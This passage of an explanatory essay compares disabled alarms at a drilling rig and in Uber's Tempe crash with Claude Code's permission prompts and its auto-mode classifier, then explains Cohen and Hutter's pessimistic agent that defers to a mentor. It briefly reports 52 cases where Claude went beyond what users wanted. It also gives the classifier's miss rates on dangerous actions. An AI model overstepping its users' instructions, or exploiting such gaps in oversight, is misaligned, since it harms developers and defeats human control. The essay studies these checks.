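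Most of these claims can be true together. The detectors could have been working while their link to the siren was off, and people could have heard an alarm that someone sounded by hand. Williams thought an automatic alarm would probably have sounded before the explosion if the link had been on. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the crew had broken procedure by not sounding the general alarm after two gas detectors activated, according to gCaptain's review. An earlier siren might have given people more time to get away from the gas.

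If the Coast Guard is right, the people serving as backup on the rig failed to act even though they had the information they needed. The safety driver in Tempe might also have failed to act on an earlier alert. The rig is weaker evidence about false alarms than Guam, because the motive for switching off its safeguard rests largely on one man's account of what his managers told him.

### AI agents that ask permission

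AI coding agents write software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A wrong command can delete work or expose a password, so many agents ask the developer before acting. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests were for harmless actions, so they resembled false alarms.

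Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that developers approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the rate was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they did push back on larger, less frequent questions.

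Many users also turned off the permission requests altogether. Claude Code has a setting that skips every permission check, and Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in its name. Checks were bypassed from the start in 25 per cent of interactive sessions. Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and about 48 per cent of active command-line users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. In this case, the people who switched off the safeguard were the ones it was interrupting, and often nothing replaced it. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

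Anthropic responded by asking developers less often while keeping the check. In "auto mode", launched in March 2026, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in place of the developer. A fast filter, instructed to block anything doubtful, checks each action first. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons through the case before deciding.

Anthropic reported that the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, and that the second look cut this to 0.4 per cent. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent. That figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so it is imprecise. The trade-off is the same as in Tempe, where a second look also removed real alarms along with false ones.

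Unlike ATG's rule, auto mode gives the agent the reason for a block, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the person. If no person is available, it shut downs. Anthropic made each false alarm less disruptive, which allowed it to keep a check that people would otherwise have turned off.

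It also tested the check against human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a pattern that resembles automation complacency.

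The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also benefits from a result that favours its product. Still, the gap is large, and developers would have to be much more careful than the testers to close it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

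### A cautious agent with a mentor

These systems involve a person according to rules that their designers chose by judgement. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked whether an agent could work out for itself when to involve one, with a mathematical guarantee.

Their agent is an idealised one that learns by trying to maximise a reward. It considers many possible models of how the world works and gives each a probability, which it updates as it learns. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen fraction, *β*. It then judges each plan by the kept model in which that plan does worst, and picks the plan whose worst case is best:

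chosen plan = argmax over *π* of ( min over *ν* of *V*(*π*, *ν*) )

Here *π* is a plan, *ν* is one of the kept models, and *V* is the reward the agent expects from that plan if that model is true. An invented example with three models shows the effect of *β*.

| Model | Probability | Reward from a new plan | Reward from a familiar plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 37% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
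| C | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent using the average would choose the new plan, which scores 0.84, over the familiar plan, which scores 0.60. With *β* at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only models A and B and makes the same choice, because the new plan's worst score is 0.8. With *β* at 0.98, it must also keep model C, which lowers the new plan's worst score to 0, so it chooses the familiar plan.

An agent this cautious would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who may be a person. At each step, the agent randomly picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the next action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case score of zero.

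Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The designers do not need to describe the event or even think of it, although it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, by an action of its own, is at most

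(1 − *β*) / (*cw*)

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The other term, *c*, compares this with the probability of a "doom" model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can tell the two apart, so evidence never rules out the doom model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account and avoids the event.

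The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 1 per cent and *c* is 1 in 1,000, *β* must be above 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. The proof also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that the rewards it actually receives never fall to zero. No real computer can run the agent exactly except in very simple cases, and the results about performance and asking for help give no time limit.

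The proof assumes little about the mentor. The mentor must choose an action whenever the agent asks, and the mentor's way of choosing must be among those the agent considers possible. The mentor need not be competent or careful, but if the mentor is poor, the agent is only guaranteed to do as well as that poor mentor. The safety result also doesn't cover the mentor's own actions, so the theorem still holds if the mentor causes a disaster, and designers have to trust the mentor not to cause one.

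ATG also relied on a mentor, the safety driver, but its software didn't alert the driver in time. When Cohen and Hutter's agent defers, the mentor knows it and picks the next action. Uber's software deferred by holding back braking for a second without any alert. Vasquez was looking down for part of that second, so the car kept going without anyone having decided that it should. A pessimistic agent would have had to treat continuing as an action too, and compare its worst plausible outcome, hitting a person at about 40 mph, with the worst outcome of braking, probably a rear-end crash.

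This would not have solved ATG's problem with false alarms, because someone still has to choose *β*. Suppose an alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If *β* is 0.95, the agent can ignore that chance, however bad the collision would be. If *β* is 0.9995, the agent has to consider it, and would brake for nearly every false alarm. The theory also lets the agent wait for the mentor's answer, but the Volvo was covering about 19 metres every second.

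### Why accidents are a biased sample

Investigators examined the warning at Guam because an airliner had crashed. If other control centres switched off a troublesome alarm and had no accident, there would be no accident report about them. Such reports also leave out the places where staff put up with false alarms or fixed their cause. Guam and Tempe therefore show that false alarms can lead people to disable useful safeguards, but not how often people do so or how often an accident follows.

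Hindsight adds to the bias. PBS reported that after Williams testified about the rig, law professor Richard Nagareda described how plaintiffs can use the idea that if something bad happened, "it must have been preventable". Inhibiting an alarm looks reckless after an explosion, but it may have seemed routine during the year before.

A safeguard may also be switched off for reasons other than false alarms. Volvo's emergency braking was off in the same car that night because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands, according to the two companies. The evidence supports false alarms as the reason only for Uber's own system, but someone who knew only that both were off might have assumed the same reason for both.

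Anthropic's figures avoid part of this problem because they include sessions where nothing went wrong. They are the best evidence here that frequent, needless interruptions lead many people to turn off a check. But they come from one company's product, and the people who bypassed the checks were mostly trying to save themselves time. Some may have bypassed them sensibly, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment where it could do little damage.

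A similar count could be made for altitude warnings. At the time of the Guam crash, the FAA required control centres to send in a brief written report whenever they inhibited the warning. Comparing those reports with later accidents and near misses would show how many centres had turned it off without harm.
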